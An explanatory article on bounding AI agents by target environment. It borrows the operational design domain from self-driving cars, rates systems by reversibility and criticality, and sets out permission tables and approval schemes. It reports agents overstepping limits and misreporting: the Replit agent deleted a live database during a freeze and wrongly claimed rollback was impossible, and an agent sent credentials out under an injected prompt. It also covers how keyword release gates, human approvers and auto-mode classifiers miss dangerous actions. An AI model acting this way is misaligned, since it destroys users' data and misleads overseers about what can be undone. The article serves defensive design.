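# Production, staging and sandbox environments as limits on where AI agents may act

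## What a target environment is, and the comparison with road class

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to act on computer systems towards a goal. Its target environment is the set of systems that its actions change. Those systems range from containers that an engineer can delete and rebuild in seconds to live databases, payment accounts and outgoing e-mail. The harm a mistake does depends on which system it affects. A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, but would have done no harm by deleting a disposable copy.

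A deployment bound is a stated limit on where and how an agent may act. Organisations can set that limit by target environment, for instance by letting an agent act freely on test systems but requiring a person's approval before it changes live ones. Self-driving cars are a precedent, since regulators approve them for only some classes of road.

### How an agent acts through tools

A language model on its own produces only text. The program around it, known as the harness, gives the model a list of tools, checks its output for a request to use one, carries out the request and returns the result as new input. This cycle repeats until the task ends. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write this arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates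 authority. A better model improves only M, but the harm a wrong action causes depends largely on E.

Agents act on other systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), graphical interfaces and terminals. An API is a fixed set of operations that one program offers to others. Each call names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can check who is calling, validate the request and log it. With a graphical interface, the agent works from screenshots and sends back mouse clicks and keystrokes. This gives it wider reach, since it can operate almost any program that a person can, but the effect of a click depends on which window is active and on details that the screenshot may not show. Many coding agents also type commands into a terminal, where a single line can do anything that the logged-in account permits.

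### Development, sandbox, staging and production

Software teams usually run several versions of the same system at once. Development is where programmers write and try out changes, often on their own machines with invented data. A sandbox is an isolated environment that a team can destroy without loss and that should have no effect outside itself. Staging is a copy of production in which the team rehearses a change before release, often with the same database structure and settings. Production is the live system, where a change can affect real users, customers or money.

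Teams keep production separate from staging and sandbox environments because unfinished code often fails, and the failures should happen where nobody relies on the results. Some tests are deliberately destructive, such as flooding a service with requests until it collapses or wiping a database to see whether the backup works. Separation also keeps customer records away from people and programs that don't need them. In practice, the separation is often incomplete. A staging system may share an e-mail provider or a payment processor with production, so a test message can reach a real customer's inbox.

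Zhu and Cai call the underlying difference environmental coupling. They grade it from synthetic or resettable state, through bounded live services, to shared social and physical settings where effects are hard to reverse. A well-built sandbox belongs at the resettable end. Staging's place on the scale depends on what it shares with production, which its name does not indicate.

### The operational design domain and road class

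An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which its driving system "is specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition. It comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats it. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Under the international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, only a level 5 system, the highest grade of driving automation, has an unlimited ODD.

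Road class is a major part of such a description because it determines which hazards a car will meet. ASAM, an automotive standards association, contrasts the operational design domain (ODD) of a low-speed shuttle, which may be a set of fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, with that of a motorway system, which may be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules, makes the same distinction in its regulation on automated lane keeping, which lets drivers activate the system only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Meeting those terms doesn't show how a car responds to a child stepping off a kerb, so approval for motorways doesn't extend to city streets.

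A regulator can also narrow an ODD by road class, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did in November 2026. The DMV approves the ODD of driverless cars in the state. On 21 November 2025 it had approved Waymo's expansion into further parts of northern and southern California, according to *Advice Letter 0004*, which the robotaxi company filed with another state regulator. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November 2026. Three cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101, and another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The cars kept running on surface streets, where Waymo reported more than half a million trips a week.

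Road class was too coarse a limit in this case, because work zones had appeared on the freeways without changing their class. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May over the same problem, then resumed them in late July. The DMV has therefore made lifting the ban depend on how the cars behave. Waymo must show that they detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) identify this gap more generally in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. An operational design domain (ODD) describes where a system may operate but not what it must demonstrably do there, so they add 21 behavioural competencies across highway, urban and hub domains. A safety case must also cover the edge of the domain. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks for evidence that a vehicle operates safely within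 its stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by other means.

### Proposals for an ODD for AI systems

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed applying the ODD to AI in general. She objected that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without fixing the conditions of use, which makes the risks of a general-purpose model impossible to assess because it has too many possible applications. She pointed out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for generic vehicles. Her example of a domain limit is a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city roads or in bad weather.

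Her taxonomy has five categories: application or domain, users and agents, vector (the surface through which harm can arise, such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics, and assets. An assessor records each hazard with an entry for every category, multiplies its probability by its severity to get a risk index, adds mitigations, and recalculates the index. None of the five categories is the target environment. Suppose a hospital's agent might delete patient records through an API. Deleting them from a staging copy or from the live database would receive the same entries under domain, vector and assets, and only the severity score would differ. Khlaaf invites users to add categories, so the omission is easy to repair. She was also writing in March 2023 about models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which mostly produced text and images for people to read or view.

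A more recent proposal deals with agents directly. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, want every claim that an agent is reliable to state its scope, which they write as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

For a deployment D, T is the degree of autonomy, O the operational design domain (ODD), A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and C the controls around the agent. The ODD covers the use case, the data, the operational scope, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. The consequences of failure matter most for target environments, because they are the main difference between a live ledger and a copy of one. Hsu and colleagues also require the agent to notice when a request, resource or state lies outside its assessed domain and then to halt, refuse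 or escalate. If the agent carries on instead, the claim is false. For example, a market research agent should refuse to act on margin calls.

Their scheme distinguishes sandbox from production, but not on the ODD axis, which has no value for "staging" or "production". They treat an agent in a sandboxed test environment with read-only credentials as "a different risk object" from the same product with production credentials, but they record that difference in the identity of the deployment. They list segregation from production among the controls. Their worked example of a coding agent comes closer to putting the target environment in the ODD, because its domain consists of named internal services and excludes customer-facing systems and production deployment. That example suggests that practitioners will want the target environment in the ODD whether or not the schema has a slot for it.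 If it were included, a move from staging to production would call for fresh evidence, because under their rules an expansion to a new ODD ordinarily voids the claim.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define the ODD as a certified subset of the world states an agent could reach. They describe those states along five dimensions (physical, perceptual, contextual, governance and social), and their running example is a care robot whose plan includes a room closed for a clinical procedure. The dimensions do not include production and test systems, but they do include access restrictions and authorisation rules, which could cover a production boundary. Unlike Hsu and colleagues, they give the job of detecting when the agent is outside its domain to a separate layer outside the language model. This layer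 estimates the current state, decides whether it is within the domain, and blocks any part of the plan that is not. For software targets this looks safer, because an agent often has few signs of which environment it is in.

### Where the comparison holds and where it weakens

The most important similarity between target environments and road classes is that the same action has different stakes in different places. A command that empties a table of orders does no harm in a sandbox. In staging, colleagues may lose a morning while somebody reloads the copy, and in production, customers don't get the goods they paid for. As with roads, evidence that an agent is safe in one environment doesn't establish that it is safe in another. Zhu and Cai warn against inferring from an agent's success on a replica of a website that it will operate safely on live accounts, since the replica has no affected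 people, no changing terms of service and no institution to appeal to.

However, a car is on one road at a time, while a single agent session can have a terminal open in a sandbox, a browser logged in to a production dashboard and access to a company mailbox. For systems made of several agents, Hsu and colleagues define the domain to include the union of the agents' domains and the channel between them. By the same reasoning, the target environment of a single agent with several credentials is everything it can change using any of them, so a limit written for the sandbox alone covers only part of that environment.

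An agent can also cross from one environment to another much faster than a car can leave a motorway. A car takes a slip road, which gives it time to slow down, alert a driver or pull over. An agent can move from staging to production by using a different password or changing one word in a server's address. If the same credential works in both environments, it doesn't even need a different password. If its first call to production is a deletion, the damage happens as it crosses, leaving no time to reach the safe state that a vehicle's safety case relies on.

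Barriers, signs and the absence of pedestrians distinguish a motorway from other roads. A live database can have the same tables, column names and plausible customers as its copy, because engineers build staging to resemble production as closely as they can, and the two become harder to tell apart as the copy improves. Zhu and Cai make the related point about simulated worlds that a vast generated landscape may run inside a simulator anyone can reset, while a short API call may alter records at a real bank. An agent for market research can recognise a margin call from the wording of the request, but the wording of "delete the old orders" doesn't show which database will lose them.

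Software has one advantage over roads in that it can block access itself, as when a database rejects a password. Hsu and colleagues use this property in their requirements for platforms on which staff build their own agents. They say that the software should make actions outside a stated set unavailable, and that prohibiting those actions by policy alone is not enough.

### The environment an agent runs in and the one it changes

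An agent can act on systems other than the machine it runs on, and much confusion about "sandboxed" agents comes from treating that machine as the place where the agent acts. In Zhu and Cai's notation, sandboxes and credential handling are parts of the harness H, whereas consequences arise in the environment E. A container, a walled-off space on a computer with its own files and processes, protects the host machine from what the agent does inside it, but it doesn't protect a database elsewhere that the agent can reach over the network. An agent in a container is acting on production if it holds a production password and has a route to the server that accepts it.

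| Where the agent runs | What it can reach | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed container | Nothing outside the container | The container |
| Sealed container | Live database, with a password that allows writing | The container and production |
| Programmer's laptop | Staging, with a key that works only there | The laptop and staging |
| Isolated virtual machine | Live database, with read-only access | The virtual machine; private data can still leak |

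Hsu and colleagues compare a sandboxed agent with read-only credentials to one with production credentials, so their example changes both where the agent runs and which credentials it has. The second row of the table shows the combination they leave out, which is the most likely to mislead a reviewer who asks only whether the agent runs in a sandbox.

An agent can sometimes change production without a production password. Many teams set up their code repository so that merging a change into the main branch releases it automatically, so an agent that may merge can alter the live service. Hsu and colleagues prohibit such routes for their coding agent. It may open a pull request, which is a proposal for a change, but may not merge, deploy, alter branch protection, change the configuration of the release pipeline or read stored secrets. An agent can also reach production through people. Zhu and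 Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace with an interface through which an agent can post a task, accept an applicant and release payment, and they note that an agent could use it to buy physical presence or access that it cannot get from inside its container. An accurate statement of the target environment therefore has to cover everything the agent can change through its credentials, network connections and spending power.

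## Rating systems by reversibility and criticality

Once an organisation has listed everything an agent can change, it has to decide how dangerous each item is, which it can do by rating every system on two scales. Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost somebody can undo the effect of an action. Criticality is how much harm occurs while a system is wrong or unavailable, whether or not anyone can restore it.

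Take an online shop whose agent can reach six systems:

- a disposable container, where it writes and tests code
- a staging database, which the shop refills every night from live orders
- the live order database
- the control plane, which is the cloud provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting servers and storage
- an account with a payment processor, from which it can issue refunds
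- an e-mail service that can write to all 40,000 customers

### The worst action the access allows

The rating starts from what the agent's credentials permit, because its task is a poor guide to the damage it could do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, a Claude agent asked to renumber pages also destroyed a year of lecture notes. The shop may want its agent only to correct misspelt addresses in the live database, but if the agent's password also lets it delete tables, the worst it could do is delete every order.

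For each worst action, the shop asks whether anyone can undo it, who could, how long it would take and what would stay lost. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition and fail the other two. They sort actions into five classes on this basis.

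| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Counting yesterday's orders |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, bounded cost | Cancelling a courier booking for a fixed fee |
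| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to the control plane |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation exists | Sending one customer's address to another |

When an action has several effects, the highest class applies. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, instead gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, based on the tools the task uses. The ratio may help in planning a task, but it is safer to base a deployment bound on the worst action, because one bulk e-mail among ninety-nine harmless steps can leave the ratio almost unchanged.

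These ratings are judgements, and people disagree about them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, and gave R4 to 115 of the 203 that have any effect. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of the new ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi is a co-author, so this was not an independent check. But some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who would carry out the recovery, so the shop should record those assumptions beside each rating.

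### Why one scale is not enough

An online shop that rated its systems on reversibility alone would let an agent change traffic routing freely but require approval to delete photographs from a 2014 staff party. If the agent sent visitors to an address where nothing is running, an engineer could restore the old routing rule in seconds, but every customer would get an error page until then. If the agent deleted the only copy of the photographs, nobody could recover them, but the loss might not matter to anyone.

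Waghmare and Sufi don't offer their classes as a substitute for a severity rating, because an action that someone can later correct may still do serious harm first.

For criticality, the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* from NIST, the US standards agency, starts from an existing federal scheme in which agencies rate each system low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Rating the three separately is useful for agents because many agent errors leave a system running. If the shop's agent sets every price to £1, the website stays up and orders increase. The harm grows for as long as the prices are wrong, and a monitor that only checks whether the site responds will not detect the error.

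### Recovery point and recovery time

Two measures from disaster planning quantify reversibility. NIST defines the recovery point objective (RPO) as the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation can recover its data, given its latest backup. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest a resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and the business becomes unacceptable. If the shop backs up its orders every hour on the hour, a deletion at 14:55 loses 55 minutes of orders. If its RTO is two hours, the database should be working again by 16:55.

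NIST also defines a maximum tolerable downtime, the total outage the system's owner will accept for a business process. The RTO normally has to be shorter, because staff need time after restoration to redo lost work. Faster recovery costs more, so NIST advises balancing the cost of downtime against the cost of recovery. Its examples range from tape backup for low-impact systems to mirrored systems for critical ones.

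A mirror is a weak defence against an agent. It protects against a failed disk by immediately copying every change to a second machine, so it copies the agent's deletions too. Backups have a similar problem when an error is discovered late. If the agent scrambles delivery addresses on Monday and staff notice on Thursday, the latest backup also contains the scrambled addresses. The shop must restore a copy from before the error, if it still has one, and then rebuild three days of orders.

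### Undoing and compensating

Database designers distinguished undoing an action from making up for it decades before agents existed. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described a transaction as a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. The system can cancel a transaction completely until it commits, when its changes become permanent. After that, only another transaction can alter its effects. In Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid a worker makes a second payment, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. Gray also set apart "real" actions that no program can undo, such as a cash dispenser handing out notes.

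Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned compensation into a procedure for long jobs. A saga is a sequence of transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, in which each step Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if the job stops after step j,

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Compensation undoes what a step was meant to do, but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. For example, a program that cancels an airline seat must subtract one from the current number of reservations. It can't write back the old number, because other passengers may have booked in the meantime.

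An agent that restores an old copy can erase changes other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi had a test program restore a whole file after somebody else had edited a different paragraph, and the restoration erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. In a small database, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its initial state, but also deleted a row that another user had since added. Classical planning research, as summarised in *POLAR* (2026), calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Creating the table was reversible by that definition, even though undoing it lost another user's work. The shop should therefore check what else an undo would remove, especially in the live order database, where new orders arrive every minute.

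Compensation can fail as well. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software designers, advises making each compensating step safe to repeat in case the first attempt fails partway. Otherwise, repeating a refund command may pay the customer twice.

### Payments and messages

A refund doesn't erase a payment. Both entries stay in the accounts, the processor may keep its fee, and the customer has been without the money for some days. How much a payer can recover also depends on whether it paid too little or too much. Gray's employer could correct an underpayment on its own by paying more, but a shop that has paid out too much needs someone else to return the money.

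In the shop's worst case on its payment account, which is of this second kind, the agent refunds a month of orders that nobody returned. Chargebacks don't help, because they let a cardholder dispute a charge but give the merchant no claim on a refund sent in error. In the United States, a credit-card holder has 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error in writing. Nacha, which governs the American automated clearing house network for bank transfers, allows a reversal within five banking days for errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount, but the money may have left the account by then. A wire through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer service, is final once the receiving bank is credited. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. That is a sensible default for outgoing money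 unless the shop knows that the recipient will cooperate.

E-mail is even harder to reverse. Gmail's "undo" button works by holding a message back for up to 30 seconds, and Outlook's recall function reaches only mailboxes within the same organisation. Once an outside mail server accepts a message, the sender has no command to remove it.

Researchers disagree about whether a second message makes up for the first. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest a letter explaining the problem, and *Task-State Governance* counts a wrong notification as something a cancellation message can offset. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even where the sender can delete the stored copy. Which view fits depends on the content of the message. A correction repairs most of the damage if the shop's agent gives customers the wrong delivery day, but if it e-mails them each other's home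 addresses, no later message can undo the leak. Since the agent can send either message, the shop should base the e-mail service's rating on the leak.

An agent can also disclose data without an e-mail account, for example by putting it into the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any call able to carry data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 29 of these runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have held all 29 actions for approval, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. It would have caught the other eleven because it treats web requests as possible leaks. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared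 with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Replaying recorded runs can't show how a live agent would have reacted to a refusal, but the results suggest that "read-only" web access belongs on the shop's list of outgoing channels.

### Expected loss per action

The two scales come together in an estimate of expected loss:

E = p × (uV + R + hT)

Here p is the chance that an action causes the worst case, V is the value of the data or money at stake, u is the share of V that nobody can recover, R is the cost of restoration, h is the loss per hour, and T is the number of hours until the system is fixed, including the time before anyone notices the problem. Reversibility affects u, R and T, and criticality mainly affects h. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that p is 1 in 1,000 for every system and that the shop has tested its hourly backup.

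| System and worst action | V | u | R | h | T | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container: delete unsaved work | £20 | 100% | £0 | £0 | 0 | £20 | £0.02 |
| Staging database: delete all tables | £2,000 | 10% | £300 | £100 | 3 | £800 | £0.80 |
| Live database: delete all orders | £400,000 | 1% | £2,000 | £3,000 | 2 | £12,000 | £12 |
| E-mail: leak customer details | £30,000 | 100% | £5,000 | £0 | 0 | £35,000 | £35 |
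| Payments: refund a month of orders | £150,000 | 30% | £5,000 | £500 | 10 | £55,000 | £55 |
| Control plane: delete servers and database | £400,000 | 1% | £28,000 | £3,000 | 24 | £104,000 | £104 |

The live database comes fourth, behind the e-mail service, even though its data is worth far more. Engineers can recover most of that value from a good backup, but they can't undo the leak of an address. The control plane comes first because damage there can extend to both the database and the servers that run the shop, and engineers would then have to rebuild everything before the shop could take another order.

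Nobody has a good estimate of p, the probability that the agent errs, but the ranking doesn't depend on p if it is the same for every system, because it multiplies every row equally. It may differ, though, because an agent that has practised on the staging database a thousand times could be less likely to err there than in an unfamiliar payment interface. A shop should also consider the loss from a single incident, because the expected loss can hide a ruinous one. With £80,000 in the bank, the shop can survive the refund error but not the loss of its control plane.

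### An untested backup

The £12 for the live database depends on a restoration that works. Suppose the shop has never tried one, and its engineers put the chance of failure at one in four. If the backup fails, staff can rebuild some orders from payment records and old e-mails, but 60% of the value is gone, the work costs £20,000 and the shop is closed for 48 hours. The loss is then £240,000 + £20,000 + £144,000 = £404,000. Weighting the two outcomes gives

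0.75 × £12,000 + 0.25 × £404,000 = £110,000,

or £110 per action. The live database moves from fourth place to second, above payments and e-mail. It overtakes the e-mail service once the chance of a failed restoration exceeds about 6%, and payments at about 11%. The control plane relies on the same backup, so its figure rises by the same £98, to £202. If the control plane can also delete the backup, the failure is certain and the figure is £496.

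In October 2026, a Swedish television series became an example of a missing backup, though probably not of a rogue agent. Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the series beyond recovery. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed the claim and put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. After investigating, it blamed human error and said no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's programme director said that a backup had failed.

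The raw footage survived the deletion, so the producers could edit the series again, but TV4 had to move the premiere from November into 2027. A rating for that server would have needed separate entries for the footage, which was safe, and the edit, which could be recovered only by redoing it. The same deletion by an agent would have done as much damage.

### A staging system that sends real e-mail

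The shop's staging database holds real customers' addresses. If staging also shares the live e-mail service, an agent testing a "your order is cancelled" template can send it to 40,000 people. Deleting the staging tables still has an expected loss of £0.80, but the shop must rate sending mail from staging at £35, the same as sending it from production. Staging therefore needs a separate rating for each kind of action, as does a staging checkout that holds a live payment key.

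Waghmare and Sufi build this into their rules. An organisation may lower the class of an action in a particular environment if it documents the reason, but it may not lower the class of an action that still discloses information. The shop can rate the action as a test only when no real person can receive the message, for instance because the staging mail server stores messages without delivering them. Replacing the customers' addresses with invented ones also works, but only until the next nightly refill restores the real ones.

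## Deciding what an agent may do in each environment

Once the online shop has rated its systems, it can write a permission table. Each row is an environment or, within production, a single system. Each column is a kind of action, and each entry takes one of four values:

- act freely: the agent proceeds and nobody routinely checks
- act and report: the agent proceeds, and a named person reads the record afterwards
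- propose for approval: the agent prepares the action and a person decides whether it happens
- barred: the agent can't take the action, whatever anyone tells it

| Environment | Read | Create | Change | Delete | Send or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable container | Act freely | Act freely | Act freely | Act freely | Barred |
| Staging database | Act and report | Act freely | Act and report | Propose for approval | Barred |
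| Live order database | Act and report | Barred | Propose for approval | Barred | – |
| Control plane | Act and report | Propose for approval | Propose for approval | Barred | – |
| Payment account | Act and report | Barred | Barred | Barred | Propose for approval |
| E-mail service | Act and report | Act freely (drafts) | Propose for approval (templates) | Barred | Propose for approval |

In the table, a dash marks an action that the system doesn't offer. The agent isn't allowed to send e-mail from staging because the shop's staging system still uses the live e-mail service.

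### Why environment and action both matter

Rules for what an agent may do work better when they depend on both the action and the environment. A rule based only on the action would treat all deletions alike, so it would either require the agent to get permission to clear temporary files out of its own container or allow it to delete the live orders. A rule based only on the environment would treat counting yesterday's orders like deleting them, since both happen in production.

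The rule for an action in production can be looser than the rule for one in staging. Counting live orders in production changes nothing, so the agent may do it and report. Deleting the staging tables would cost the shop about £800 and take up hours of its programmers' time, so the agent has to ask first.

Read access is safe only if the agent can't pass on what it reads. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt with a harmful step among routine instructions. The step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

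An entry may therefore have to change during a session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent that may send data outside the company only until it reads something confidential. The shop can use Waghmare and Sufi's rule for this, so that once its agent has opened customer records, it needs approval to contact any web address that isn't on an approved list.

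### The difficult entries

The rule for reading staging is the same as the rule for reading production, because staging holds a copy of real customers' details. If those details were invented, the agent could read staging freely.

Whether an agent may delete data in staging is harder to decide. Staging exists so that people can break things, but several programmers share it, and the next nightly refill may be twelve hours away. Even letting the agent delete only tables it created would be unsafe, because other users may have added rows to them, as in Waghmare and Sufi's test. It is better to give the agent a private copy of the staging database, where it can delete freely.

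Changes can do as much damage as deletions. An agent that blanks every address in staging has in effect deleted them, although the database records an update. The shop therefore counts any change to more than 100 rows as a deletion.

The shop most wants to hand over the job of correcting misspelt addresses in the live database. A correction is easy to reverse if the agent keeps the old value, but a wrong one can send a parcel to a stranger. If sixty corrections come up in a day, approving each one separately would wear out the approver, so the agent should submit them in one daily list with the old and new addresses side by side.

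Refunds also need approval, and the manager can do more than approve or reject them. Tallam lists six other responses: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. If the agent proposes refunding forty orders but only three customers returned anything, the manager can narrow the request to those three.

The table would need another row if the agent could act on other companies' systems, such as a courier's booking site. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency warned the public about an agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The shop can't restore a courier's records from its own backup, so its agent should propose any change there for approval.

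### Replit's code freeze

An agent can still take actions that the table bars if the table exists only as an instruction. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose product builds applications from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in production was to change. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin's instruction barred the deletion, but the software still let the agent act freely in production.

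The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. The agent had violated the freeze and was also wrong about what could be undone, so the shop should not let an agent decide whether an action is reversible enough to go ahead.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically and improve its rollback system. The company was also working on a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. Separate databases restrict the agent to one row of the table, while a planning mode restricts it to the "read" column in every row. *Deployment*, a page in a community-written guide to agents, recommends that the harness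 enforce such a mode by blocking writes, deletions, messages and payments, instead of relying on a paragraph in the prompt alone.

### Whether to bar agents from production

Engineers disagree about whether an agent should have any access to production. Some think it should hand over changes for people to review and release. Others think it should get limited access that expands with the need and the evidence that it is safe. Anthropic has published a good case for each view.

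Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with agents, adopts the principle that an agent may act up to the production gate but not past it. Agent jobs hold no production credentials by default. The agent submits its work as pull requests, and a named release manager authorises each release. This removes the agent's direct route to the worst outcomes and lets a reviewer see the whole change before it reaches customers. It also keeps duties separate, because the agent that wrote the code can't approve it. The missing credentials are the main safeguard, because the playbook's sample gate is a script that checks commands for the words "deploy" and "production", and a release command with different wording would get past it.

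Human approval takes reviewers' time. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the number of reviewers doesn't grow to match, either changes queue up or people approve code they haven't read. During an outage that costs the shop £3,000 an hour, a two-hour wait for a release manager also costs it £6,000.

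The case for graded access starts from faults that appear only in live systems. In a training example from Anthropic, an insurer's website stores each answer about a claim for 60 seconds, until a release sets that time to zero. A few testers in staging might never notice, but thousands of customers reloading the page could overload the server. To find the cause, somebody has to look at live traffic. The example ties the agent's access to how far the error rate departs from its 30-day baseline, measured in standard deviations (σ):

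| Departure from baseline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1σ | A script logs it |
| 2σ | The agent diagnoses the fault with read-only tools |
| 3σ | The agent may open a pull request or trigger one pre-approved rollback |

A script with no AI model in it measures the departure and selects the tier, so the agent can't raise its own tier. Anthropic has gone further with its own systems. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. It argues that withholding agents now means giving up more, because they can do more work.

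Graded access has its own risk, because each added permission increases the damage an agent could do. Anthropic's record of its agents' misbehaviour includes attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Even read-only access exposes customers' data. Rolling back to an older version of the software can also cause harm, for instance when that version can't read orders saved by the newer one.

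Supporters of a ban can reply that an agent doesn't need production access to diagnose a fault, because engineers can give it logs, error counts and a copy of the data with the names removed. Supporters of graded access can answer that the copy may leave out the record that causes the fault, and that an engineer who runs the agent's queries without understanding them adds delay and little safety. The playbook advises making rollback the most rehearsed procedure and practising it regularly in staging.

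The two views are close, since the playbook that bars agents from releasing software also contains the three tiers. They agree that an agent shouldn't make new, unreviewed changes to production. The shop still has to decide whether the agent may read live data and whether it may reverse a recent release. It can allow both if it has closed the agent's outgoing channels and tested the rollback, so its control-plane row should have one exception that lets the agent trigger that rollback and report it. For anything else in production, the agent should send a proposal to a person or take no action.

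### Approval as a safeguard

"Propose for approval" protects the shop only if the approver notices when something is wrong. Claude Code originally asked users before running a command or changing a file, and they approved 93% of the time, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

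A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Still, they missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often is not enough by itself.

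Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn the safeguard off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled.

Anthropic's response was auto mode, which it introduced in March 2026 and made the default on most of its individual and team plans in August. A second AI model, the classifier, checks risky actions in place of the user. As first described, it works in these steps:

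1. Actions that can't alter anything, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check.
2. For everything else, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If it flags the action, it reasons through the same information at length and decides again.
4. The agent receives any refusal with the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

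The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps out hostile text from web pages. However, it also makes limits based on environment harder to enforce, because the classifier can't tell that a database is live if only a tool's output reveals this.

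In Anthropic's first tests, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

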